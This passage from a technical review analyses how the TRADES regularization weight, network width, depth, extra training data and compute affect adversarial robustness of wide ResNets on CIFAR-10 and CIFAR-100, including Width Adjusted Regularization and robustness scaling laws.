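| Dataset | Attack | λ = 6 (%) | λ = 12 (%) | λ = 18 (%) | Gain from 6 to 18 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-20 | 54.23 | 55.80 | 56.29 | 2.06 |
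| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 54.02 | 54.41 | 54.57 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | FAB | 52.68 | 53.57 | 54.06 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 57.64 | 57.72 | 58.04 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-20 | 30.48 | 31.75 | 32.98 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | C&W | 27.98 | 29.25 | 29.83 | 1.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | FAB | 27.00 | 28.14 | 28.78 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | Square | 30.45 | 31.23 | 32.02 | 1.57 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain in robust accuracy from raising λ from 6 to 18 is only about a quarter as large under C&W and Square as under PGD. Under FAB, the strictest of the four attacks, it is about two-thirds as large. Natural accuracy falls by 2.7 points over the same range, so the trade-off looks good under PGD, reasonable under FAB and poor under C&W and Square.

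One likely reason is that TRADES trains against attacks that, like PGD, take gradient steps based on the network's predicted probabilities, so a heavier penalty helps most against attacks of that kind. C&W uses the gap between scores instead. The gain shrinks much less on CIFAR-100, which is the paper's strongest evidence that λ = 6 is too small for a wide network.

The best regularization weight rises with width under all four attacks on both datasets. Of the three values tested, 6 is best at width factor 1, 12 at factor 5 and 18 at factor 10. (In the full PGD grid, the best value for factor 1 was 9, which this test did not include.) The four attacks were presumably run on the same trained networks, so they aren't four independent confirmations, but agreement across two datasets is still good evidence.

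With λ tuned this way, the model with width factor 10 beats the one with width factor 5 by 1.51 points on CIFAR-10 under the FAB attack. The gap is 0.55 points when both use λ = 6, so fixing λ understates the benefit of width.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that small regularization weights make training less stable and that PGD-10 then overstates robustness more, so PGD could be biased in favour of the smaller weights. The warning sign is a PGD-10 accuracy well above the accuracy under Square. None of the three WRN-34-10s on CIFAR-10 shows this sign, since each scores higher under Square than under PGD-20.

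Raising λ from 1 to 6 clearly improves robustness under any attack, while the gain from 6 to 18 is smaller and depends on how robustness is measured. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a WRN-34-10 trained with λ = 1 reached 49.27% under PGD-20 and 46.62% under AutoAttack. The original TRADES model, with the same network and λ = 6, scores 53.08% under AutoAttack. Different groups trained the two models, but the 6.5-point gap is too large for that to explain.

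The DenseNet results support the trend only weakly. With a growth rate of 64, λ = 12 is the best of the three values under every attack, but beats λ = 6 by just 0.10 to 0.36 points. With λ = 18, accuracy under Square is two points lower than with λ = 6. The thin DenseNet, with a growth rate of 12, does best at λ = 6 under every attack except C&W.

Adversarial weight perturbation, the method that also trains against small changes to the weights, gives a different optimum at the same width. These are Wu and colleagues' results for a WRN-34-10:

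| λ | Robust accuracy (%) | Natural accuracy (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.01 | 84.82 | 73.95 |
| 12 | 59.34 | 81.20 | 76.65 |
| 18 | 58.72 | 78.43 | 77.54 |

Here λ = 12 works better than 18, which is worse than the default. Even the best choice raises robust accuracy by only 0.33 points and lowers natural accuracy by 3.6. This method already makes the network more stable, so the penalty probably helps less. The best λ depends on the whole training method, so a rule based on width alone can't be right for every method.

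### Width Adjusted Regularization

Trying six values of λ on a large network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues propose Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR) to avoid the search. They assume that the best ratio between the clean loss and the penalty stays roughly the same at every width, even though the best λ changes. They measure this ratio, ζ, on a thin network with a well-tuned λ, then adjust λ while training the wide network to keep its ratio near ζ.

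For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It attacks every image in the batch.
2. It computes the clean loss, l_nat, and the robustness penalty, l_rob.
3. It updates λ by the rule below, where α is a step size of 0.1.
4. It takes an ordinary training step on the loss l_nat + λ·l_rob, using the new λ.

$$\lambda_t = \max\Big(\lambda_{t-1} + \alpha\Big(\zeta - \frac{l_{\text{nat}}}{l_{\text{rob}}}\Big),\; 0\Big)$$

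The target in the paper's example is ζ = 30. Suppose λ is currently 10, the clean loss is 0.60 and the penalty is 0.025. The ratio is 0.60/0.025 = 24, which is 6 below the target, so λ rises by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, to 10.6. The network then trains on a loss of 0.60 + 10.6 × 0.025 = 0.865. If the penalty had been 0.015, the ratio would have been 40, and λ would have fallen from 10 to 9.

The lower clean loss and higher penalty of a wide network both make the ratio smaller, so the rule pushes λ up.

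λ starts at zero. An untrained network gives almost the same prediction for every image, so the penalty is tiny, the ratio is far above 30 and λ stays at zero. Training therefore begins on the clean loss alone. Once the network has learned enough for attacks to work, the ratio drops below the target and λ starts to rise. It can rise by at most 3 per batch (0.1 × 30), because the ratio can't be negative. There are about 390 batches in each pass through the data, so λ can reach its working range quickly. Wu and colleagues report that α needs no tuning.

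They found the target on a network with a widening factor of 0.5, whose best λ was 6. That search took 18 GPU hours. They then compared WAR with leaving λ at 6 and with trying all six values:

| Network | Method | Final λ | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | Fixed | 6 | 47.81 | 30 |
| WRN-34-1 | Manual | 9 | 48.01 | 72 |
| WRN-34-1 | WAR | 9.12 | 48.06 | 30 |
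| WRN-34-5 | Fixed | 6 | 54.45 | 38 |
| WRN-34-5 | Manual | 12 | 55.61 | 120 |
| WRN-34-5 | WAR | 14.37 | 55.62 | 38 |
| WRN-34-10 | Fixed | 6 | 54.18 | 50 |
| WRN-34-10 | Manual | 18 | 56.43 | 192 |
| WRN-34-10 | WAR | 16.43 | 56.46 | 50 |

WAR matches manual tuning at every width and takes about a quarter of the time on the largest network. The times for WAR and for the fixed λ both include the 18 hours spent on the thin network.

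This result is useful, but it is a lenient test of the constant-ratio assumption, because the peaks are so flat that WAR could miss the best λ by several units and still come within half a point of the best accuracy. The amount of compute saved also depends partly on the baseline. Training the WRN-34-10 with λ = 12 and no search would give 55.98% in 32 GPU hours, although one would have to know in advance that 12 was a sensible choice.

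### The comparison with TRADES under AutoAttack

Wu and colleagues report that a WRN-34-10 trained with WAR reaches 54.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.65 points above the original TRADES model. With the 500,000 extra images from Carmon and colleagues, a WRN-28-10 trained with WAR reaches 60.02%, 0.49 points above their own network. Doubling the width to a WRN-28-20 raises accuracy to 61.84%.

Wu and colleagues copied their comparison scores from the AutoAttack leaderboard, so those networks were trained differently from the WAR network. The WAR network used the new learning-rate schedule, which works much like early stopping, while the original TRADES model did not. Wu and colleagues found this schedule the most effective for CIFAR-10 without extra data. Some of the 1.65 points may therefore come from a reduction in robust overfitting.

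A learning-rate schedule can have an effect of that size. Gowal and colleagues compared three schedules on a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training and early stopping. Cutting the learning rate tenfold at two points gave 50.80%, while two smoother schedules gave 47.49% and 47.73%.

To separate the two effects, we would need the AutoAttack score of a WRN-34-10 trained with λ = 6 on the new schedule. The closest figure is that network's 52.68% under FAB alone. AutoAttack includes a version of FAB and three other attacks, so the full score should be no higher than 52.68%, slightly below the original TRADES model's score. On this evidence, the larger λ would explain the improvement.

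However, the FAB and AutoAttack figures are hard to reconcile. The WAR network scored 54.73% under AutoAttack, higher than the 54.06% that the network with λ = 18 scored under FAB, although the two do equally well under PGD. Either the networks differ in a way that doesn't show up in the PGD results, or the attacks had different settings.

The comparison with extra images is probably fairer, since Wu and colleagues used the same type of learning rate schedule for it as Carmon and colleagues, a cosine schedule. They switched to it because they found overfitting much less severe with the extra data. The lead in that comparison is only half a point.

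### A fixed weight in the record models

The strongest wide ResNets since then have used a small, fixed weight. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used TRADES with λ = 5 for networks with widening factors from 4 to 16 and 6 million to 316 million parameters, and for the WRN-94-16 that leads RobustBench. That weight is less than a third of the value Wu and colleagues found best at widening factor 10, even though the WRN-94-16 is wider.

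The weight, λ = 5, came from a recipe that Zekai Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues ran preliminary experiments on the learning rate and batch size, and chose both according to the amount of data, but they report no comparison of different weights. Their scaling laws predict the TRADES loss at λ = 5, so we can't use them to predict how another weight would have done.

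The record therefore shows that a very wide network can do extremely well with λ = 5, but not that 5 is the best value. If the trend from ordinary CIFAR-10 training carried over, the WRN-94-16 would have gained from a much larger weight.

The need for a larger regularization weight in wider networks may not fully carry over to training on large synthetic datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on up to 500 million synthetic samples, drawn from 300 million different images, and in the runs behind their scaling laws the network saw almost every image only once. This gives the network little opportunity to overfit particular images, so a heavy penalty may have less overfitting to correct.

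Two changes that put more emphasis on robustness helped less when the networks had 500,000 extra images to learn from. WAR's lead shrank from 1.65 points to 0.49 with the extra images, although the change of schedule affects the first figure. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.01 points by training against larger perturbations without the extra images, but only 0.36 with them.

The missing experiment would train networks of two or three widths on tens of millions of synthetic images, testing a grid of λ values at each width. The smaller networks from the same study as the WRN-94-16, with widening factors of 4 and 12, would be enough to show whether the best λ changes with width. They would take less computation than the WRN-94-16, whose training took over 10²¹ operations.

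### TRADES against plain training as models grow

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) offers indirect evidence from a different setting. The study fine-tuned 40 pretrained image classifiers for robustness on six small datasets, once with TRADES and once with plain adversarial training. The training attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255. After 50 epochs, the advantage of TRADES was significantly greater in larger models.

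The full ranking is based on each model's rank on clean images, three kinds of adversarial attack and common distortions such as blur. TRADES beat plain training for 3 of the 7 small models (5 to 10 million parameters), 11 of the 15 medium ones and 17 of the 18 large ones (80 to 90 million). The top ten were all large models trained with TRADES.

The researchers kept the regularization weight λ at 1 throughout. Plain adversarial training has no equivalent setting to tune, and they wanted to give neither method an unfair advantage. The result therefore suggests that larger models benefit more from adding the TRADES penalty, but it doesn't show whether they need a larger λ. The models also differed in design and pretraining, and width was only one part of the difference in size.

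Wu and colleagues' grids contain a similar pattern for width itself. At the default weights, TRADES is 0.2 points behind plain training at factor 1 under PGD, then 3.6 ahead at factor 5 and 4.1 ahead at factor 10. When each method uses its best λ, TRADES is 1.2 points behind at factor 1 and ahead by 1.3 and 0.7 at the other two widths. Much of its apparent advantage on wide networks comes from the fact that plain training at λ = 1 puts too little weight on robustness for networks of that size. (With 53.78% in place of the suspicious figure, the lead at factor 10 would be 2.7 points.)

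### The learning rate also depends on width

Every network in these grids started with a learning rate of 0.1. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and its best value can also change with width. A wide network that does badly with λ = 6 and a rate of 0.1 might therefore need a different λ, a different rate, or both.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows the problem in ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers and between 256 and 8,192 units per layer. With the usual way of setting starting weights and one learning rate for all layers (the standard parametrization), the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten over that range. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network performed very badly or failed to train.

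A tiny network shows why. Suppose it has one input x and n hidden units, with no ReLUs, so its output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i u_i x$$

At the standard initialization, each uᵢ has variance 1 and each vᵢ has variance 1/n. The products uᵢvᵢ have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum starts at about the same size for any n. One training step with a learning rate of 1 then adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ, where θ depends on the data and the error. This adds the term θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²)x to the output. Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel, and the term is about θnx, which means the same step changes the output ten times as much in a network ten times as wide.

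A smaller learning rate would prevent this, but it would also slow down layers that weren't moving too fast. *Tensor Programs V* therefore recommends a different parametrization, which scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to its width. The best overall learning rate then stays almost the same as the network widens.

Under the standard parametrization, a wider network can fit its training data worse than a narrower one if both use the same large learning rate. This effect has nothing to do with adversarial robustness, but it resembles the finding that a WRN-34-10 does no better than a WRN-34-5 at λ = 6. Wide ResNets differ from these simple networks in many ways, so the shift in their best learning rate could be much smaller. But Gowal and colleagues found that the best schedule depended on network size in adversarial training with extra data. On a WRN-28-10, dropping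 the rate in steps beat a cosine schedule by 0.54 points, while on a WRN-70-16 with weight averaging, the cosine schedule was 0.24 points better.

The learning rate and λ also interact. Each training step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient of l_nat + λ·l_rob. Tripling λ triples the penalty's contribution to that step, much as a larger learning rate would, but leaves the clean loss's contribution unchanged. The best λ at a learning rate of 0.1 may therefore not be the best at 0.05. We cannot tell from the published grids whether a better learning rate for the WRN-34-10 would move its best λ closer to 6 or further from it.

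*Tensor Programs V* says that regularization settings such as dropout and weight decay should not be expected to carry over from small models to large ones, even with the new parametrization, because the right amount depends on both model size and the amount of data. λ differs somewhat from these settings because it also defines how much robustness to attacks should count relative to accuracy on clean images. If the comparison still holds, it supports Wu and colleagues' warning against copying λ from a small network, and it is an equally good reason not to copy their λ = 18 to a network trained on millions of synthetic images.

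Separating the two effects would take a grid of runs over λ and the learning rate at each width. Wu and colleagues needed 32 GPU hours to train one WRN-34-10, so testing six values of λ with four learning rates would take 768 GPU hours at that width, before any repeat runs.

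## How much robustness width buys compared with depth, data and compute

Doubling the widening factor from 10 to 20 usually adds one or two points of robust accuracy but quadruples both the number of weights and the computation per image. Someone with a fixed budget could instead add layers, find more training images or train for longer. In the published experiments, extra images have helped far more than extra width, and extra layers have helped slightly more than extra width for the same number of weights.

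### Comparisons that change only the width

The comparisons below hold depth and data fixed. Gowal and colleagues' "Combined" attack combines two attacks from AutoAttack with a third, MultiTargeted. On CIFAR-10, its results were within about 0.1 points of AutoAttack's wherever they ran both.

| Source | Widening factor | Held fixed | Extra images | Attack | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
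| Wu and colleagues | 5 to 10 | 34 layers, TRADES at each width's best λ | None | PGD-20 | 0.82 |
| Huang and colleagues | 10-10-4 to 20-20-8 | 34 layers, plain training | None | PGD-20 | 0.36 |
| Rice and colleagues | 10 to 20 | 28 layers, plain training | None | PGD-10 | 1.4 |
| Three RobustBench pairs | 10 to 20 | 34 layers, one method per pair | None | AutoAttack | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 10 to 20 | 28, 34, 40 or 46 layers, plain training | None | Combined | 0.98 to 1.73 |
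| Gowal and colleagues | 10 to 20 | 28, 34, 40 or 46 layers, plain training | 500,000 | Combined | 1.49 to 2.38 |
| Wu and colleagues | 10 to 20 | 28 layers, WAR | 500,000 | AutoAttack | 1.82 |

Every gain is positive, and the larger ones mostly come from networks trained with extra images. The last row uses WAR, which adjusts λ to suit each network, and shows a gain of 1.82 points, from 60.02% for a WRN-28-10 to 61.84% for a WRN-28-20. Gowal and colleagues used plain training, which keeps λ at 1, and gained 1.49 points with the same depth and extra images. A better λ may therefore make width slightly more useful, but a difference of 0.33 points could easily be noise.

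The PGD results are less reliable, especially for large networks. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART and extra images, and it scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under their combined attack. An error of ten points would exceed every gain in the table.

### Width and depth in one grid

Gowal and colleagues trained every combination of four depths and three widening factors, with and without 500,000 extra images. They used plain adversarial training with the ordinary ReLU activation and stopped each run early. For each size they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on held-out images, except that the WRN-28-10 figures are averages over ten runs. These are the robust accuracies under the combined attack:

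| Layers | Factor 10 (%) | Factor 15 (%) | Factor 20 (%) | Factor 10, extra images (%) | Factor 15, extra images (%) | Factor 20, extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 | 51.79 | 51.78 | 58.41 | 59.81 | 59.90 |
| 34 | 51.18 | 51.12 | 52.91 | 58.52 | 59.61 | 60.90 |
| 40 | 51.89 | 52.18 | 53.19 | 59.47 | 60.44 | 60.97 |
| 46 | 52.02 | 52.74 | 53.24 | 59.40 | 60.56 | 61.14 |

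The overall trends are clear, although a larger network sometimes scores lower than the next smaller one. This is expected, because repeat runs of the same network have a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. Increasing the width factor from 10 to 20 adds 1.3 points on average without extra images and 1.8 with them. Increasing the depth from 28 to 46 layers adds 1.2 points without extra images and 1.0 with them.

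Width and depth therefore look about equally useful, but doubling the width quadruples the number of weights, while going from 28 to 46 layers multiplies it by only 1.8. The fairest comparison in the grid is between the WRN-28-20 and the WRN-46-15, which both have about 147 million weights and took about five hours to train. The deeper, narrower network is ahead by 0.96 points without extra images and by 0.66 with them. The WRN-46-10, with less than half the weights of the WRN-28-20, matches it without extra images (52.02% against 51.78%) but falls half a point behind with them.

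The grid may understate the value of width, because plain training seems to put too little weight on robustness in wide networks. Nobody has repeated the grid with λ tuned for each size. Depth also has diminishing returns. Gowal and colleagues' record WRN-70-16 beat their WRN-34-20 by only 0.34 points.

The grid also bears on the dispute about stability, since it gives no sign that very wide networks lose a larger share of their correct answers under attack. Raising the width factor from 10 to 20 increased the share that survived in seven of the eight comparisons. With extra images, the share rose at every depth, by 1.1 to 2.1 points. In Wu and colleagues' networks, by contrast, it fell between factors 5 and 10 under plain training. Their attack was weaker and their training schedule different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

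### Extra images against extra width

Adding the 500,000 images raised robust accuracy by 7.3 to 8.5 points at every network size in the grid. The smallest network trained with the extra images beat the largest one trained without them by more than five points, although the largest has about seven times as many weights.

The extra images also required less computation than the extra width. Gowal and colleagues' runs processed about 10 million images without them, counting repeats, and about 20 million with them. Doubling the computation to use the extra images improved robustness by over seven points, while quadrupling it by doubling the width added one or two. The images have to be new, though. When Gowal and colleagues trained for twice as long on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, robust overfitting lowered the WRN-28-10's robustness by 0.64 points.

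Extra images help with both natural accuracy and stability. Carmon and colleagues' model showed signs of this in Wu and colleagues' comparison of nine published models, but those models differed in many other ways. In a controlled test with Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10, the extra images raised natural accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93% and the share of correct answers that survived the attack from 59.9% to 64.2%. More data can therefore improve both, whereas a larger λ increases stability but lowers natural accuracy.

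The quality of the images matters as well as their number. Gowal and colleagues selected images from a large web collection that an ordinary classifier most confidently assigned to a CIFAR-10 class. Going from 200,000 images to 500,000 added 1.83 points, but a further increase to a million lost 0.23, probably because the lower-ranked images fitted the classes less well. Raising the extra images' share of each batch from half to 70% added 0.95 points without requiring more data or compute.

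Another way to use extra computation is to strengthen the training attack. Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 16 improved robustness by about half a point, with or without extra images. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so training takes about 1.5 times as much computation. Per unit of computation, adding steps improves robustness about as much as widening does.

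### Recipe and size in the 2020 records

Gowal and colleagues also trained smaller networks with the recipe behind their record models (TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU), which makes it possible to separate the effect of the recipe from that of size, with and without extra images. These are AutoAttack figures:

| Extra images | Earlier best (%) | New recipe, same size (%) | New recipe, WRN-70-16 (%) | Gain from recipe (points) | Gain from size (points) |
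|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.74 (WRN-34-20) | 56.86 | 57.20 | 3.12 | 0.34 |
| 500,000 | 59.53 (WRN-28-10) | 62.80 | 65.88 | 3.27 | 3.08 |

Increasing network size seems to help nine times as much with extra images, but the increase in size was also much larger in that comparison. The networks trained with extra images were WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16, which has more than seven times as many weights, while those trained without them were WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16, which has 1.4 times as many.

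Neither step isolates width, because the one without extra images makes the network deeper and narrower, while the one with them makes it deeper and wider. The grid gives a rough way to divide the 3.08 points. With extra images, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-15 adds 2.15 points, of which widening accounts for 1.16 or 1.40, depending on whether one deepens or widens first. Width might then explain about half of the 3.08 points, if gains under plain training carry over to the new recipe.

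The 3.27 points credited to the recipe probably come partly from better data. Gowal and colleagues selected their own 500,000 images, and when they trained the WRN-70-16 on Carmon and colleagues' images instead, it scored 0.8 points lower under the combined attack.

### A smoother activation in narrow networks

If a narrow network's main problem is overfitting, reducing overfitting might partly substitute for width. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla et al., 2021) tested this by changing the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while SiLU, defined as x·sigmoid(x), has a similar shape but bends gradually.

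They measure the bend by the largest second derivative of the activation, σ″. In a two-layer network f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the second derivatives of the output with respect to the image are

$$\nabla_x^2 f(x) = W_1^\top\, \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\, W_1$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If σ″ is small and the weights stay the same size, the output is close to a straight line near each image. The network then has less freedom to bend its decision boundary around individual training images. Singla and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as a proof.

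Their experiments on ResNet-18 fit it well. At the end of training, the ReLU network classified 82.5% of attacked training images correctly but only 49.3% of attacked test images, a gap of 33 points. With SiLU the gap was 7 points. A sharp corner isn't a problem in itself, because Leaky ReLU, which also has one but lets part of each negative value through, had a gap of only 4 points when it let half through.

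They then trained 28-layer wide ResNets of different widths with each activation, using plain adversarial training and a ten-step PGD attack. A SiLU network with a widening factor of 4 did as well as a ReLU network with a factor of 15, which has about 14 times as many weights. But in wide networks, the two activations had about the same robust error.

This comparison overstates SiLU's advantage. Singla and colleagues averaged results over the last three passes through the data and didn't stop early, so the ReLU networks had overfitted. Factor 4 is also close to the width at which Rice and colleagues' fully trained ReLU networks performed worst, just before the second descent. Early stopping removes most of SiLU's advantage, at least on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, SiLU led ReLU by 24.3% to 18.8% at the end of training, but the two were nearly level at their best checkpoints, at 25.8% and 25.9%.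 On CIFAR-10, ReLU was 1.65 points ahead at the best checkpoint. Some of the benefit of width in a fully trained ReLU network is therefore protection against overfitting, which early stopping provides without extra width.

### A scaling law for model size and data

The largest study of size and data is by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted this formula to the results:

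$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and L is the TRADES loss (with λ = 5) on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term is the loss due to the limited size of the network, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images.

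B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measure by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the statistics of synthetic and real images, and is zero when they match. The fitted values are

$$A = 6.69,\quad \alpha = 0.24,\quad \beta = 0.23,\quad B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28},\quad E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Their best image generator had an FID of 1.65, which makes B′ about 7.5 and E′ about 0.56.

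They fitted the main constants to runs on that generator's images, and the two FID exponents to runs on three other sets. The formula then predicted the losses well on two sets they had left out. A separate straight-line fit converts loss into accuracy, in which each 0.01 increase in loss lowers accuracy by about 0.75 points. This conversion has an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounts for 98% of the variation in accuracy, but this does not measure how well the scaling law itself fits.

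Because α and β are nearly equal, doubling the number of parameters or images shrinks the corresponding term of the loss by about 15%. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, so the most compute-efficient way to lower the loss is to increase both at about the same rate. With poor images, more of any added computation should go to model size. For the worst generator, with an FID of 35.54, a related analysis found that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of computation and the best number of images as the 0.27 power.

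The previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that it was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation, they trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more than three times as many images, and it reached 71.59%. Their WRN-94-16, with roughly seven times the training computation, reached 73.71%.

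The WRN-82-8's win over the wider WRN-70-16 isn't a clean test of width, because depth and data changed too.

### What the scaling law implies for width

The formula contains only the total number of parameters, so it treats a WRN-28-20 and a WRN-46-15 as the same network, despite the gap that Gowal and colleagues found between them. It can still estimate the gain from widening at a fixed depth. Bartoldson and colleagues trained several networks that differ only in width, but they report those runs as loss curves and not as separate accuracies. Putting the parameter counts into the formula gives these predictions. The last row is for a pair they didn't train.

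| Change in width | Parameters (millions) | Predicted gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 to WRN-28-12 | 6 to 53 | 4.8 |
| WRN-82-4 to WRN-82-12 | 20 to 178 | 3.6 |
| WRN-82-12 to WRN-82-16 | 178 to 316 | 0.7 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-28-20 | 36 to 146 | 2.2 |

The last prediction is slightly above the 1.5 and 1.8 points measured for the same change in experiments with 500,000 extra images. The agreement is good, considering that the formula comes from much larger datasets and a different activation function.

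The predicted gain is the same however many images there are, because the formula adds separate terms for size and data. This can't be exactly right, because small networks did worse than the formula predicts on large sets of good images, so Bartoldson and colleagues left runs of that kind out of the fit. A very narrow network probably loses more than the table suggests when data is plentiful.

The formula also shows why widening can reduce robustness when compute is fixed. Widening the WRN-82-8 to a WRN-82-16 would quadruple its parameters, so the same compute would cover a quarter of the images, or roughly 90 million instead of 350 million. The larger network would gain 1.8 points from its size but lose 2.3 from training on fewer images, a net loss of half a point.

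Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network with half the ideal number of parameters can reach the same loss with only about 10% more training computation. Halving the parameters means reducing the widening factor by about 30%, for example from 10 to 7, and the smaller network needs less computation every time someone uses it.

For the WRN-94-16, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 74% and divides the missing 26 points as follows:

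| Source of the shortfall | Points |
|---|---|
| Limited network size | 4.4 |
| Limited number of images | 5.6 |
| Imperfect synthetic images | 6.1 |
| Remaining loss, even with perfect images | 10.2 |

These figures are rough because the published constants are rounded and using the formula here requires slight extrapolation. They suggest that no amount of extra width or depth would raise this network's robust accuracy by more than four or five points if the training images stayed the same.

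### The predicted ceiling

The prediction that robust accuracy levels off near 90% comes from the last row of that table and assumes an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images. With the best generator in the study, the same formula gives a limit of about 84%.

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the cause of the limit by examining the 2,629 attacked test images that the WRN-94-16 got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. By the study's criteria, 727 of the images no longer recognizably showed their original class, either because they had become ambiguous or because they clearly looked like something else. If people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model got right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the formula's ceiling.

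Three colleagues are a small sample, and the agreement between the two figures may be partly luck. A second version of the formula, which models image quality differently, has a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the ceiling at about 87%. Still, the study casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. If some attacked images have changed class, no network, however wide, should be expected to give them their original labels. With the 727 images removed, the WRN-94-16 scores 79.49%.

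Even human-level robustness is far out of reach by scaling alone. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their record-setting model used.

### More compute without much more data

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about scaling. They adversarially trained 320 networks in four sizes (WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16), varying the loss, activation, number of attack steps, training length and whether training included a million synthetic images.

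They sorted the runs into 19 bins by training computation, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each bin and fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

The exponent is only 0.01, so ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. The fit is somewhat loose, with an R² of 0.76.

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a larger gain, about three points for ten times the computation, starting from the WRN-82-8. This is probably because they increased the number of images along with the size of the network. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million synthetic images in their 2023 study, so extra computation could only go into larger networks, stronger attacks or more passes over the same images.

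Debenedetti and colleagues trained a second model to predict robust accuracy from the training settings. Its predictions depended most on synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters. Robust accuracy depended heavily on the loss and on weight averaging without synthetic images, but adding them made those choices matter less and size matter more. That fits Gowal and colleagues' grid, where doubling the width gained half a point more with extra images than without.

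Debenedetti and colleagues included one pair of networks that differ only in width, WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20, but their analysis pools all four sizes by parameter count. The best of their 320 networks reached 60.14%. The results also depend on details of the training code. One setup with a published result of 63.58% reached only 59.92% when they rebuilt it from scratch, and they couldn't find the cause. That 3.7-point gap is larger than any gain from doubling the width in the controlled comparisons.

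### Compact robust networks

Recent work has made smaller networks more robust without widening them throughout. For example, the ViT-B/2 that Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained in 2025 is about as large and as robust as the WRN-82-8. Both networks needed very long training on synthetic images, so they save computation mainly at inference.

*GRAPE* (2026) adds width during adversarial training. It starts with a ResNet-style network that has fewer channels inside its residual blocks, then adds channels in stages. To choose where they go, it measures how many independent directions each block's features use on attacked images. Blocks that use most of their available directions are short of capacity, so they get the new channels.

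The finished network reached 56.94% under PGD-20, compared with 51.70% for a standard ResNet-18 after plain adversarial training. It had 21.4% fewer parameters and needed almost the same computation. A second version added channels in a fixed order, ended up with the standard ResNet-18 architecture and reached 56.52%, so choosing where to put the channels accounts for only about 0.4 points of the 5.2-point gain.

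The rest need not come from growing the network gradually, because both versions also stabilize the weights during training, using a method adapted from adversarial weight perturbation, and the plain baseline doesn't. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, weight perturbation added nearly five points on a fixed-width WRN-34-10. Isolating the effect of gradual widening would require comparing *GRAPE* with an ordinary ResNet-18 that uses the same stabilization from the start, and testing both under AutoAttack.
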